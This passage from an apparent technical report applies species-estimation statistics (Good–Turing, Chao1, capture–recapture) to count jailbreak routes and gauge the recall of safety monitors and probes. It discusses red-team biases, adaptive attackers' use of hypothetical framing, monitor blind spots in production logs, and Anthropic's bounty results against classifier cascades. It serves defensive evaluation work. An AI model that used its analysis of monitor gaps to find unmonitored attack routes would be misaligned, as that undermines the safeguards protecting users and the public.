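where f₂ is the number of routes seen twice. The developer would then know about 40 of 49 routes, or 82 percent, even though those 40 account for 97.6 percent of attacks. The other nine may matter more than their frequency suggests, because a determined attacker will look for routes that the monitor misses.

### How the estimators performed in software testing

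*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these estimators to fuzzers, programs that look for faults in software by feeding it millions of altered inputs. Each input corresponds to an animal, and its path through the code corresponds to the animal's species. After 12 hours on an image-processing library, one fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The Good–Turing estimate was that 7 in a million further inputs would find a new path, but the Chao1 estimate was that the fuzzer had found only 77.6 percent of the paths it could reach.

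The fuzzer ran for a week, so its later results can be used to check the 12-hour estimate. The 12-hour figures imply about 6,370 paths in total. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the earlier one was about 18 percent too high, and the fuzzer had found 91 percent of the paths after 12 hours. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing such estimators more systematically, since testers use them to decide when to stop fuzzing.

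Böhme also examined a simpler measure of progress, the time since the last discovery. The discovery rates it implied were very unreliable, sometimes changing by four orders of magnitude within seconds. Two weeks without a new discovery therefore isn't enough to show that a red team has found nearly every route.

### Comparing what two teams find

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of routes from the overlap between two searches. Suppose one red team finds 20 routes, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found half of all routes, the total is

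20 × 15/10 = 30

The teams have seen 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different routes, so about five remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the lists are so short, and a standard formula gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 36 routes in total.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every route is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 60 routes, 10 of them well known, and both teams find all 10. Of the other 50, the first team finds 10 at random and the second finds 5, so they should have about one of those in common. The lists again have 20 and 15 routes, with 11 in common, and the estimate is 27, less than half the true number. The estimate will also be too low if the teams read the same research or share ideas.

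If a manager sends the teams to look in different places, they will find fewer of the same routes and the estimate will be too high. With only two routes in common, it would be 150. A developer who wants a good estimate should give both teams the same instructions and have them work separately, but different instructions are better for finding as many routes as possible.

### Related work on language models

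No published study seems to have used Good–Turing or capture–recapture estimators to count jailbreak routes, but some have used such estimators for other purposes. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), for example, estimates how many theorems a language model knows but hasn't stated.

In a study of sensors, *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) counts a situation as uncovered if there are too few examples of it to support reliable predictions, even if it has occurred. This broader definition would suit probes, because a route seen once is in the catalogue but gives a developer almost nothing to train on. In the example with 500 attacks, the same take-one-out reasoning implies that routes seen at most once should account for (12 + 2 × 8)/500, or 5.6 percent, of future attacks.

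These methods also assume that the set of routes is fixed. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of known ways in which language models fail grows logarithmically with the number of failures observed. If the number of known attack routes grew the same way, going from 1,000 to 10,000 attacks would reveal as many new routes as going from 100 to 1,000, and no catalogue would ever be complete. This hypothesis has not yet been tested directly by counting the failure types in samples of increasing size. A developer with a large red-team log could run this test on attack routes by drawing random subsets of the log.

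### Attacks and logs are not random samples

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that future attacks come from the same source as past ones, but attackers repeat methods that work. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an adaptive attacker's prompts for each harmful behaviour became 37 to 39 percent less varied by round 12, while the attacker's success rate stayed above its starting level. The attacker increasingly used hypothetical framing. Part of the decline in variety reflects changes in prompt length, and the experiment had no comparison group, so it could not establish the cause.

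If such an attacker adds 4,500 variants of its best attack to the log of 500, the Good–Turing estimate falls from 2.4 to 0.24 percent. The lower estimate may be a fair forecast for that attacker, but the number of routes that somebody else might try has not changed.

Automated attack methods also differ greatly in how varied their prompts are. *OpenRT* (2026) measured this diversity, and the most varied method scored 0.82. Three methods scored below 0.001 because their prompts were virtually identical, so a test of 300 prompts from one of them would be close to a single trial. A method with low diversity can still be effective, as one that scored only 0.174 succeeded in 97.5 percent of attacks on GPT-5.2.

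Human red teams have their own biases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the risks a team finds can depend on its members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tested model's access to tools. Adaptive searches can also make sudden progress. In Böhme's tests, the fuzzer had reached 70.5 percent of the code after ten minutes and was forecast to reach 71.7 percent after fifteen, but it reached 83.3 percent. A red team that discovers one new trick may similarly find many routes at once.

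Production logs have a more serious bias because, like the escalated traffic in a cascade, they mostly show what the monitor flagged. A Good–Turing estimate based on them therefore covers only new routes that the monitor would already catch.

Randomly checking unflagged conversations, as suggested earlier for cascades, partly corrects this. Suppose the monitor catches 500 attacks, and reviewers find three more in a 1 percent sample of everything else. Each of the three represents about 100, so the monitor missed about 300 attacks and its recall is 500/800, or 62.5 percent. Because this estimate rests on only three attacks, recall could be anywhere from about 36 to 89 percent. The reviewers will also miss some well-disguised attacks, which makes all of these recall figures too high.

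### Deciding when two routes are different

All the counts depend on how the developer defines a separate route. If every differently worded prompt counts as its own route, all 500 attacks in the example are unique and the Good–Turing estimate is 100 percent. The estimate falls to zero if the developer groups all the attacks into one route.

Iyer and colleagues found a wide range of attacks. The 932 papers they reviewed contained 6,366 mentions of attacks, which they merged into 2,521 distinct ones. They sorted these into 507 types and then into the 24 cells. One attack, which optimises a string of characters, appeared under 29 names. When two people sorted the same attacks, they chose the same cell 86 percent of the time.

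After a peak in late 2023, about 18 percent of newly reported attacks appeared to be new. This figure resembles a Good–Turing estimate, but it probably overstates the share of real attacks that are new, because researchers have a reason to publish new attacks and criminals can reuse old ones.

A probe developer can usefully count two attack styles as one route if a probe trained on either style also detects the other with, say, 80 percent recall at the chosen false-positive rate. The number of routes then relates directly to the number of probes the developer might need. However, the result depends on the probe's design, and detection may transfer in only one direction.

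A developer could define routes without depending on one probe by grouping attacks with similar activations into clusters and counting each cluster as a route. *UCS* (2026) uses clusters as the species in a Good–Turing estimate, though its purpose is to choose examples for a prompt. The developer would still have to choose the layer and how similar two activations must be, and both choices affect the number of clusters. The clusters may also follow topic or language instead of how the model arrives at a harmful output.

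Causal interventions are a stronger test because they change the model's internal state and measure the effect. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2, described earlier, reversing either the hate or the adult content direction had the same effect on hateful instructions, while reversing the political campaigning direction had a weaker effect. The team didn't use these results to count routes, but if directions with the same effect are grouped together, hate and adult content might count as one route and political campaigning as another. The experiments changed how the model judged instructions, so a developer would still need to show that the same grouping applies when the model produces harmful output.

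A catalogue based on one model's activations may not suit another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports variation even between models with the same training. In its audits, annotators confirmed only 58 to 60 percent of the successful attacks that a language model judge reported on two sets of jailbreaks. If 5 of the 12 routes seen once in the earlier example were errors of this kind by the judge, the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 2.4 to 1.4 percent.

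### Anthropic's red-teaming results

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack the four systems compared in the previous section. They tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The intervals in the table are calculated here from the published counts, assuming that the number of vulnerabilities follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if they were rare and independent.

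| System | Guarded model | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two external classifiers in a cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe and external classifier in a cascade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

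The production system, in the last row, has the lowest rate, but its interval overlaps with all the others. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the oldest and newest systems directly. If these two were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15 percent chance that the newest had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across both. The results favour the production system but don't establish that it is more robust.

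The true uncertainty is larger, because the queries weren't independent. The production test took about 1,736 hours for 198,000 queries, or 114 an hour, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to develop. By Kaur's reasoning, the number of separate campaigns matters more than the number of queries.

For the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid more for attacks that answered every question and less for narrower ones. Queries no longer used up participants' credits, which may have encouraged them to send more and so lowered the rate per query. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference in guarded models had little effect on their comparison of the first two systems, because earlier research found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.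 This argument is weaker for the production system, whose probe reads the guarded model's activations.

The number of queries also depends partly on the classifiers. To exclude people using the free access for other purposes, Anthropic counted only queries from users who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused. This could also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggered a refusal.

Even a precise rate would measure how often attackers succeed, not how many routes the system covers. The 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system might be 13 routes or 13 variations on one. If somebody sent another 100,000 copies of an attack that the system already blocks, the rate would fall but coverage would stay the same.

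Nobody in the production test found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers had found four in 695,000 queries against the oldest system. At that rate, the production test's 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average and none about 32 percent of the time, so finding none is weak evidence of improvement. Red-teamers also found none in 569,000 queries against the cascade of two external classifiers, but experts outside the bounty programme later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

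Anthropic required participants in the later tests to document how they developed their attacks. Sorting these records by route, including those of failed attempts, would provide the counts needed to calculate recall on each route and a Good–Turing estimate.
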